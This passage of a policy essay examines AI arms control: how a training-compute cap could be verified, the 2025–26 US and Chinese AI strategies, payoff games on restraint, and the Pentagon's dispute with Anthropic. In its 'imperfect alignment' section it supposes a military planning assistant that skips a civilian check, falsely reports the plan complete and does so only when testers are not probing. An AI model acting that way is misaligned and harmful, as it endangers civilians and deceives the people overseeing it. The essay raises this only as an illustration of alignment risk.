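Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring exposed no other secrets, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. A country that caught its rival cheating would be no worse off than without a deal. This may be too optimistic for AI, because a laboratory that has obeyed a ceiling for five years may have lost the staff and equipment it needs to resume quickly. Inspectors also cannot check what a government will want later. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that leaders change, and that rivals may expect American intentions to become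 more aggressive if powerful AI makes dominance attainable.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on how easily they can tell military equipment from civilian equipment. The more widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, the more inspectors learn about other things. Earlier attempts at arms control show both effects.

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | In wide use? | Result |
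|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits that satellites could check |
| Battleships and other warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Yes | Limits that spies could check |
| Nuclear material | No | No | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons, from the 1970s | No | Yes | Repeated failure to agree |

In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. The United States wanted to inspect both programs before it would freeze missile numbers, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American analysts could tell them apart in satellite images. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

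Civilian and military nuclear plants make much the same material, so inspectors have to go inside to tell them apart. But nuclear plants are usually isolated, and inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit because many ordinary spacecraft could ram or disable another satellite. Inspecting those spacecraft would also have revealed American secrets about intelligence and communications.

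AI seems closest to the anti-satellite case. It is a general-purpose technology, and an inspector who examined a military planning system's software might learn how the armed forces intended to fight. This helps explain why governments accept rules on how they use AI more readily than limits on what they build. Other states can observe some kinds of misuse without reading any code, though often only after the damage is done.

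A ceiling on training compute avoids part of this problem. It would apply equally to a hospital's model and an army's, so inspectors would need to know only how much computation went into a model, not what it was for. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could similarly have prevented secret mechanized armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Compliance would have been easier to check, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A training ceiling would cost less because everyone could keep using existing models, but companies would lose whatever larger models could have earned.

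### The argument that China would cheat

The most direct recent case against AI arms control comes from outside government. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would use an arms control agreement to gain an advantage. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

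They give two reasons why China would want a treaty. American companies would mostly obey it because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organizations did not. China is also behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if others slowed down while it sped up. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements as evidence of bad faith, and compare the asymmetry in compliance to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties.

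Cheating would be harder to hide in the United States than in China, because an American engineer who noticed a forbidden training run could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by speaking out. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States worried about the same imbalance during the Cold War, when it knew less about the closed Soviet Union than Moscow could learn about America. It responded by asking for inspections, which Dodge and Hochberg consider hopeless.

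Their account of China's wishes is less convincing. China has called for cooperation and regulation, but not for an equal ceiling on AI capability. If Beijing saw a training cap as an easy way to hold back the Americans, it would probably have asked for one by now.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI cannot be counted and capped as missiles can. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They write that the competition depends on hours of chip time, model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), engineers and electricity, and that none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". This argument appears in the article's section on the current state of AI, which, according to a closing note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote and Dodge and Hochberg edited. The section is a poor source of facts, but its argument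 deserves an answer.

The example of the brief and the phishing campaign is a good objection to a rule on use, but it does not show that inspectors cannot measure how much computing power went into building the model. It also does not fit easily with the authors' own proposal for strict export controls on chips, cloud access, software and talent, covering even chips already abroad. To enforce such controls, American officials would have to know where the chips were and who was using them. A treaty would require much of the same knowledge, but it would also give Chinese inspectors access to American data centers.

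Dodge and Hochberg's history also supports a narrower conclusion, that Versailles failed mainly in enforcement. They write that other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act. Coe and Vaynman quote British and French officials who thought that supervision inside Germany had worked while it lasted. Dodge and Hochberg also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms control between adversaries is politically impossible. By contrast, an analysis in War on the Rocks found that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

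### Counting chips and checking training runs

Researchers who favor limits propose first tracking the hardware. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they left, much as the INF sensor checked missiles. Scher and Thiergart suggest that servers around the world could then check each chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, as an alternative to inspectors and cameras in data centers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. This might suit a defense ministry because it would reveal only a chip's rough location. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies from somewhere else.

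Inspectors would then have to establish that the chips they had found were not training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center record what its chips do and show that the unexplained hours are too few for a large training run. These records would have to be nearly complete. Suppose a center has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about three days, using roughly 700,000 chip-hours. The center has almost 88 million chip-hours in a year, so even if its records accounted for 99 percent of them, the rest would be enough for a forbidden run.

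Someone also has to check that the records are true. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the work in a data center that both countries trusted, but Scher and Thiergart admit that such a center would be hard to set up. They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it could not be efficiently combined with thousands of other chips to train a model. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment, but they would not have to read any code.

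Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip. It would compare the chip's activity with what the operator had declared and report only whether the two matched. Its casing would destroy it if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They also recommended interviews and whistleblower protections, which would probably work better in the United States than in China.

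*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* objects that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Experts can measure radiation against an agreed standard, but they cannot yet look inside a model and prove that it will behave safely. This is a serious problem for a treaty on safe behavior, but it matters less for a training ceiling, because inspectors would measure chips, time and connections.

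Scher and Thiergart judge verification feasible even if states need it soon, provided that governments are determined to have it. Most of their methods needed years of further research, and they expect physical access to make up for the missing technology. The methods available earliest would expose the most, which brings back the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. A defense ministry that signed an agreement today would have to admit foreign inspectors and rely on engineers to develop less intrusive methods later.

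### Secret sites and better algorithms

Military data centers are the hardest places to inspect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) warns that states may have many AI chips at sensitive sites and refuse to include them in verification. Even a government with no hidden chips would have to convince its rivals of that. Barnett, like Scher and Thiergart, writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted and has an interest in showing that verification can work. That makes its list of obstacles more credible.

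Complete records of new chips would let inspectors see how many had gone to military sites without entering those sites. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The shell companies that supply the PLA have no reason to keep honest records, and Barnett expects governments that see a ban coming to stockpile hardware. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the remaining 10,000 could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in three days.

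The treaty could still be useful. The hidden chips would have to run for more than nine months to match a model trained with 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling. They would use electricity throughout and need engineers who might talk. The INF negotiators accepted that small violations might go undetected, and a training cap might also succeed if it reliably prevented large ones.

Spreading training over many small sites would make detection harder. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about five years to reach the ceiling. A hundred such clusters could reach it in 18 days if they worked together without losing speed. At present they would lose a great deal of speed, but researchers are improving this kind of distributed training. Barnett suggests lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look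 for suspicious traffic. Lowering the limit would bring inspectors into more laboratories, and a capable government might evade the traffic checks.

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed ceiling even if inspectors found every chip. Barnett cites estimates that training becomes between three and sixty times more efficient each year; Scher and colleagues used the figure of three. At that rate, after two years the 10,000 hidden chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^26-operation model in about one month instead of nine. At the highest rate, they could do it in less than five days after one year. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the ceiling or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

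Restrictions on research are harder to verify than limits on chips because research can be done without a factory. Barnett proposes tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret program. But a state that closes its military data centers to inspectors will probably close its classified research too, and its rivals would then have to take its word that no such research exists. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviews will reveal much less, and inspectors will have even more need to see the computers at those closed sites.

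## AI as a foundation of national power: the 2025 strategies

A government that believed AI would determine its wealth and power might refuse a cap even if it could count all of its rivals' chips. In 2025 the Trump administration made dominance in AI official policy, and China defended every country's right to develop the technology. Both governments treated AI more as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, than as a weapon, which makes giving up any of it a much greater sacrifice.

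### An enabler, for armies and everyone else

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, a submarine or a tank. AI can steer a vehicle, sort information or help a commander plan, whereas a missile does little besides damage a target. One AI technique often has several uses. Image recognition, for example, tags people's vacation photos and is also used to tag objects in drone video for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems such as AlphaGo, and his description fits the general models that came later even better.

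This breadth makes it harder to win support for a cap. A missile treaty mostly concerns the people who build missiles and those who fear them. A cap on training would also limit the models that companies, scientists and intelligence agencies use, so a defense ministry that opposed one could expect support from all of them. The ministry might also gain opponents, since anyone who fears losing a job to AI has a stake in the decision.

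Governments have a historical reason to worry about missing such a technology. According to an essay published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. If AI is the next industrial revolution, no government wants to fall behind. But those earlier shifts took more than a century, and they happened because some countries industrialized while others did not. A cap on AI that applied equally to every country would not create that division.

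Horowitz doubted that the leader in AI would necessarily stay ahead. If civilian companies keep driving progress and armies need much the same software as everyone else, the technology will spread quickly and the leader's advantage will shrink. But if the important military uses come from specialized defense research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the leader may keep its advantage. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expected the first outcome in most areas.

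Military advantage also depends heavily on how armed forces use an invention. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and saw its planes as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, and Britain lost its lead.

### What makes a technology strategic

Officials often call AI "strategic" without explaining what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to define the word. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, were asking which technologies need attention from the top of a government, and they proposed a rough formula:

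strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the technology's economic or military value. Externality measures how far companies or branches of the military, acting in their own interest, will neglect effects on the country as a whole. Nationalization measures how far those effects stay inside one country instead of reaching its rivals. Because the three are multiplied, a low score on any one lowers the product. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that AI rates 0.9 on each, for a product of about 0.73. If rivals can copy most of the benefit, so that nationalization falls to 0.3, the product drops to about 0.24. On these numbers, the rapid spread that Horowitz expected would leave AI just as important but much less worth competing over.

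Ding and Dafoe describe three situations in which companies and armed forces will not do enough by themselves. The last column of this table is an inference from their work, which does not discuss treaties.

| Why the state should pay attention | Earlier example | In AI | Effect of an equal training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spread across the economy or the military | Railroads, 1850–1890 | Use in many industries | Every industry does without more capable models |
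| Early leaders pull further ahead | Aircraft engines since 1945 | Platforms that gain users, then data, then better models | Leaders lose one way of extending their lead |
| A rival could cut off supplies | Nitrate for German explosives, 1914–1918 | Chips and the machines that make them | Countries without their own chips stay dependent |

They consider the first situation the most important for AI and think governments focus too much on the third. If they are right, a cap would affect AI where it matters most to a country.

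They also show how a government can go wrong by calling a whole industry strategic. In 1986 the US government gave machine tools this label and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models that no single country dominated. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were reducing American dependence on Japan, and the limits held them back. It would have made more sense to concentrate on the few kinds of tool that came mainly from Japan, such as grinders for ceramics.

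Officials who reject any cap because AI is strategic may be making a similar mistake. A training ceiling applies only to the largest runs, so the Pentagon would have to show that it needs models above the ceiling, not just that AI as a whole is important.

### Washington makes dominance official

Three days after returning to office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of its security, its economy and people's well-being. The order gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write a plan with the president's economic, domestic policy and budget officials. The defense secretary was to take part only if the science and national security advisers considered the department relevant, an arrangement that would be strange for a weapons program but suits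 a technology that concerns the whole government.

At an AI summit in Paris on February 11, Vice President JD Vance called AI "on par with" the invention of the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill AI, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (2025). He also said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

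In the passage of his speech that appears in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, Vance said that the United States led in AI, planned to stay ahead and possessed every component of the technology. His examples included the design of advanced chips but not their manufacture, for which American companies rely heavily on Taiwan. The speech asked for fewer limits on American AI, but according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance also accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and promised to "block such efforts".

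On July 23, the White House released the plan Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. Its introduction, quoted by Asia Times, describes a race whose winner will set the world's technical standards for AI and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) summarized the plan as treating dominance in AI as foundational to national security.

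A government that wants unchallenged dominance has a reason to refuse an equal cap on AI capability even if inspectors could verify it perfectly, because a rival that reached the cap would be its equal. *America's AI Action Plan* sets two goals, to have the most powerful AI systems and to lead in applying them, and it attributes economic growth to the second. A cap would require the United States to give up the first goal, but the country could still pursue the second.

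Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, addressed the UN Security Council on September 24. Secretary-General António Guterres had just asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for global rules covering AI from design to decommissioning. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Kratsios as replying that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows that he also called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation and said that broad overregulation makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest.

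The refusal was sweeping, but Guterres had not asked for a training cap. Kratsios objected to control by international bodies but spoke favorably of cooperation among statesmen, which leaves some room for a deal that Washington and Beijing negotiate and police themselves. He did not suggest one, and in February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that Washington rejected global governance of AI altogether, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

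Kratsios offered to help allies build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. An ally that accepted would have AI on its own soil but would depend on American suppliers to keep it current, so its AI capability would not be fully sovereign. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the administration's export policy as an effort to secure continued dominance by spreading American technology and standards worldwide.

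All of these statements came from the White House. The Pentagon had described AI in similarly broad terms in 2018, so its officials needed little persuading. In January 2026 the department issued its own AI strategy. Annett and Giordano (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the strategy makes AI "a central pillar of national power" and links defense modernization to economic competitiveness and diplomatic influence. Both work at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, but they were giving their own views. It is hard to tell from these documents whether the generals persuaded the politicians or already agreed with them.

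### China defends a right to develop

China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, the same month as the American plan, and proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, presented the Chinese plan and the proposal to the Security Council in September, at the meeting where Kratsios spoke. Ma's speech sounds like the opposite of Kratsios's, because Ma wanted the UN at the center of AI governance and called on major countries to be prudent with military AI and prevent an arms race.

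Ma, however, asked for fewer barriers to AI development, not for a limit on how capable AI may become. Ma criticized governments that cut supply chains or stretch "the concept of national security", and offered developing countries 200 training programs. China wants international rules partly because they might restrain American export controls. Washington rejects them partly out of concern that they could restrict American companies. Each government can therefore use its UN position to defend its own AI development.

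China's arms control white paper of November 2025 discusses military matters in more detail. The State Council Information Office, which speaks for the civilian government, issued it, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it in English. It states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it says China is advancing its "military intelligence", evidently meaning the intelligentization of its forces, in line with worldwide military trends and its own defense needs. Any country could justify its buildup this way, and the United States describes its own in roughly the same terms.

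The white paper calls a legally binding arms control treaty the fundamental solution for outer space and cites the draft China wrote with Russia. For military AI, it instead asks for a "governance framework based on broad consensus" and for people to keep control of weapons. The difference may reflect how early the AI talks are. It would also be consistent with China expecting to gain more from AI than from weapons in orbit. The white paper's section on AI insists that every country has the right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, which Beijing could cite against a cap on AI training.

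Russia's representative told the Security Council that AI was crucial to the national security of any state, which fits Moscow's pursuit of technological sovereignty. The representative also warned that a race to outpace rivals without making AI safe could endanger humanity, and questioned whether the council was the right place to discuss AI.

### Limits for other countries

A technology can be restricted even if it has wide civilian use. Chemicals go into almost everything, yet inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit ordinary factories. According to the white paper, they had inspected sites in China 701 times by the end of 2024, and 508 of those visits were to civilian plants. China presents this record with pride. The convention bans particular weapons and lets the chemical industry grow, so it interferes less with the economy than a training cap would. Still, the record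 makes it hard to argue that China could never let foreign inspectors into its civilian industry.

AI also depends on advanced chips, which governments can restrict. The United States already restricts their sale to China, which makes sense only if American officials believe that less computing power means less capable AI. Those officials can hardly argue that AI is too general a technology for limits to work, though inspectors might still be unable to monitor chips well enough for a treaty.

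Washington's export controls are consistent with its refusal to accept limits on American AI if its aim is dominance. Unlike a treaty, an export control is designed to hurt the rival more than the country that imposes it, it brings no foreign inspectors to American data centers, and the president can relax it whenever that seems useful. The controls are harder to reconcile with the reason Kratsios gave for refusing limits, that heavy regulation stifles innovation, because they are regulations too and are meant to slow innovation elsewhere.

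A third possibility is that American officials sincerely think AI is more dangerous in Chinese hands than in their own, as Vance's remarks imply. They would then restrict China's AI but not their own for safety reasons. A Chinese official could believe the reverse, so this belief gives neither country a reason the other would accept. American conduct fits this one-sided view of safety about as well as it fits the pursuit of advantage, but it fits a general objection to limits poorly.

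Export controls have drawbacks for the country that imposes them. Ding and Dafoe considered chipmaking machines, when American companies had about half the market. Refusing to sell these machines to China exploits its dependence on them. But the manufacturers need large sales to pay for research, and if European and Japanese competitors take the Chinese orders, the American lead may shrink. Pursuing the third goal in the table would then undermine the second, staying ahead.

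Horowitz argued that leaders might keep their advantage partly because computing power could become too expensive for most countries. If that happens, a lead will be worth more, and the leader will have more to lose from a cap. But a cap should also be easier to enforce, because fewer buyers will be purchasing huge numbers of chips. If capable AI becomes cheap instead, a cap will be harder to enforce, and the lead that a defense ministry wants to protect will be worth less.

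*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, describes traditional arms control treaties as ill-suited to AI with general human-level abilities. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The cartel would appeal to the leading countries if they ran it, but military and civilian uses of a general-purpose technology are difficult to separate.

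China has its own export control law, and its new rules on dual-use goods took effect in December 2024. The white paper praises these and condemns the "abuse" of export controls by others. Governments seem to object mainly to limits that apply to themselves. At the Security Council meeting, the defense minister of Pakistan, which is far from the frontier in AI, called for prohibiting AI applications that lack meaningful human control. The minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, also said that attempts to monopolize strategic advantage would fail. He was mainly asking for a rule on how AI is used, but his position suggests that a defense ministry's view of limits depends partly on how much AI capability it has to lose.

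### How soon the benefits arrive

The comparison with electricity also weakens one argument against a pause. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) found that electricity's largest effects on armed forces took decades to appear. Factories could buy dynamos in the 1870s, but manufacturing productivity did not show the full effect until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

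Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet carried radio by 1900, and Germany finished equipping its air force with it in 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. Senior officers disliked a device that let people on land give orders to a captain at sea.

Ding and Dafoe also found that a country needs a broad industrial base to benefit from a technology like electricity. In 1914 one of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages and took 100,000 Russian prisoners. Yet Russian submarines were close to the British standard. A small group of specialists could build good submarines, but electricity required trained people and suppliers almost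 everywhere.

If AI follows the same timetable, starting from the advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. A six-month pause would then be about one-eightieth of a forty-year process. The process would also continue during the pause, since the armed forces could learn to use the models they already had. The Pentagon seems to have much to learn about using AI. According to Annett and Giordano, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department historically deployed too little of it.

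AI may spread much faster than electricity did. Installing a chatbot does not require rewiring a warship, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal already has millions of users. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to produce benefits. They rely on a single historical case and acknowledge that AI differs from electricity, notably because it can act autonomously. However, soldiers can use a chatbot without the army reorganizing around it, so the number of users is weak evidence of reorganization.

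A better reply is that AI, unlike the dynamo, may help design its successors. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that companies were starting to use AI for AI research, which could accelerate progress. If it does, a country that stopped alone for six months might fall much further than six months behind, and it might have to wait longer than its rival for new models that could help reorganize its forces. Some uses of AI could also be useful immediately, as submarines were, because they need few people. Finding flaws in an enemy's software is a likely example.

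These are serious reasons not to pause alone, but weaker reasons to refuse a pause that rivals also observe. The safety case for such a pause grows stronger as AI becomes able to improve itself faster.

A cap on AI that lasted for decades would hurt a military more than a short pause would. In the 1880s a first-class British warship had three dynamos of about 16 kilowatts each. After the Second World War, such ships were getting generators of 1,000 kilowatts. If the world's navies had agreed in 1885 never to install a larger dynamo, they would hardly have noticed a year later, but by 1940 they would have been short of power for guns, radios and radar. Engineers would have found ways to do more with each kilowatt, as AI researchers do with each chip, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict that kind of research too. A defense ministry guided by the history of electricity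 could accept a short pause without much worry and still oppose a permanent cap.

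## The fear of falling behind becomes US policy in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to have new AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, as part of a six-page strategy (Department of War, 2026). Officials who opposed a pause in 2023 had argued that rivals would keep going, and Hegseth's order made that argument into policy with deadlines.

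### A race with no end date

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He also called it an arms race, which China had denied joining in its November 2025 white paper. The strategy mentions adversaries but names no rival country, though it has a classified annex.

Much of the policy concerns how fast the armed forces adopt AI. Hegseth called adoption rates and cycle time, roughly how long the forces take to turn a new idea into something they use, "decisive variables". Seven showcase projects must report their speed every month. One, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification. A new board can waive any requirement that Congress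 has not written into law, and officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The 30-day rule makes fast delivery of a company's latest model a primary criterion for buying from it. The rule ties the armed forces more closely to the commercial frontier, which gives the Pentagon another reason to oppose a training ceiling. But if adoption decides who wins, the United States could also win under an equal ceiling by making better use of the models that everyone may train. Hegseth listed computing power, model innovation, capital markets and data from two decades of combat operations among the American advantages. A ceiling would make the computing power less valuable without affecting the combat data.

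### How large the lead is

The estimates in The Cipher Brief of a three-to-seven-month American lead compare AI models and do not show which military is using the better one.

How quickly a military adopts new models can matter more than its country's lead in building them. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by five months, and US forces take a year to field a new model while the PLA takes four months (both adoption times are invented). US forces would then be using models twelve months behind the American frontier, while the PLA's would be nine months behind it, five from the laboratories' lag and four from adoption. The PLA would have a three-month advantage even though Chinese laboratories are behind. If the Pentagon cut its delay to one month, US forces would be eight months ahead. That eleven-month gain is more than twice the American laboratories' lead.

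This arithmetic justifies the 30-day rule better than general talk of a race does. But it covers only when soldiers get a model, and learning to fight with it takes longer. Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating AI, but gave no measurement. The PLA is evidently in a hurry too, given the short deadlines in its requests for AI software.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

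Hegseth also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not explain what he meant by "imperfect alignment."

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a language model. They train it on examples and feedback, so it may learn something slightly different from what they wanted. For example, a planning assistant rewarded for shortening the time between finding a target and recommending a strike might learn to skip the search for nearby civilians and still report that the plan is complete. If it skips the search only when it is short of time, testers who give it plenty may never notice. According to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of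 California in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, such risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

Hegseth may instead have been telling officials not to wait until every office agrees, since elsewhere in the strategy he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that fit together. The technical meaning seems more natural in a paragraph about fielding AI quickly, but the text is ambiguous.

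He did not estimate either risk. His strategy, like the Pentagon's 2018 strategy, leaves out a limit that would also slow rivals. Such a limit would reduce both risks, because American forces would be in less danger of falling behind and engineers would have more time to fix the models.

### When restraint pays

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how much a country's outcome depends on its rival's choice. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

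| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries. Racing alone brings an advantage, but the racer still bears the expense and danger of the race. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint yields 4p on average, while racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only if p exceeds 2/3. A country that thinks its rival is less likely than that to hold back does better on average by racing, even though both would gain from mutual restraint.

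A defense ministry might need far more trust before it agrees to stop. If it thinks that stopping alone could lose a war, it may value that outcome at −10 instead of 0. The expected value of restraint is then 4p − 10(1 − p), or 14p − 10, and restraint is the better choice only if p, the chance that the other country also stops, exceeds 12/13, about 92 percent. The Pentagon's top AI officer had this outcome in mind in September when rejecting a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". Both countries still prefer mutual restraint, though, so reliable inspection could make a deal possible.

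Trust doesn't make restraint the better choice if racing alone is the best outcome. If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3 and restraint alone again pays 0, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint pays 4p, which is higher only if p exceeds 2, and no probability exceeds 1. Even a country certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

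Inspection might still work here by making cheating less rewarding. Suppose the rival keeps its word, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheater before it gains anything. If they catch it, the rival starts racing too. The expected value of cheating is then 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement once d exceeds one-third.

Imperfect alignment lowers the payoff from racing. If it does so by 1 on average, the threshold for stopping in the original game falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If stopping alone means a loss of 10, the same reduction lowers the threshold only from about 92 percent to about 85. Hegseth's ranking is therefore reasonable if falling behind would be catastrophic and flawed AI would do little harm. People who fear that humans could lose control of AI would expect much greater harm from racing. If that harm is great enough, a country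 should stop even if its rival does not, provided that stopping keeps it safe. It might not, because a rival's AI that escapes control could harm everyone.

American officials have not made clear which payoffs they are assuming. If they expect the race to last, they must think p is close to zero, and then racing is right in all three versions of the game unless flawed AI is very harmful. If they want dominance, they would most like to race alone. An official who merely distrusts China and one who wants to stay ahead of it will recommend the same policy until somebody offers a limit that inspectors can check.

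### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also dealt with limits set by AI suppliers. It gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which would prevent suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows.

By then the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic about such a clause for months. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department still cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In the fall, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic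 dropped most of them but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The company had different reasons for the two refusals. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, though a better model might remove that objection. It objected to surveillance partly on legal grounds, because AI can combine information about people in ways that existing law did not foresee, and a better model would make that problem worse.

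Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

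Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

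The formal designation is dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied the company a fair procedure, and misused the law on supply-chain risks. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

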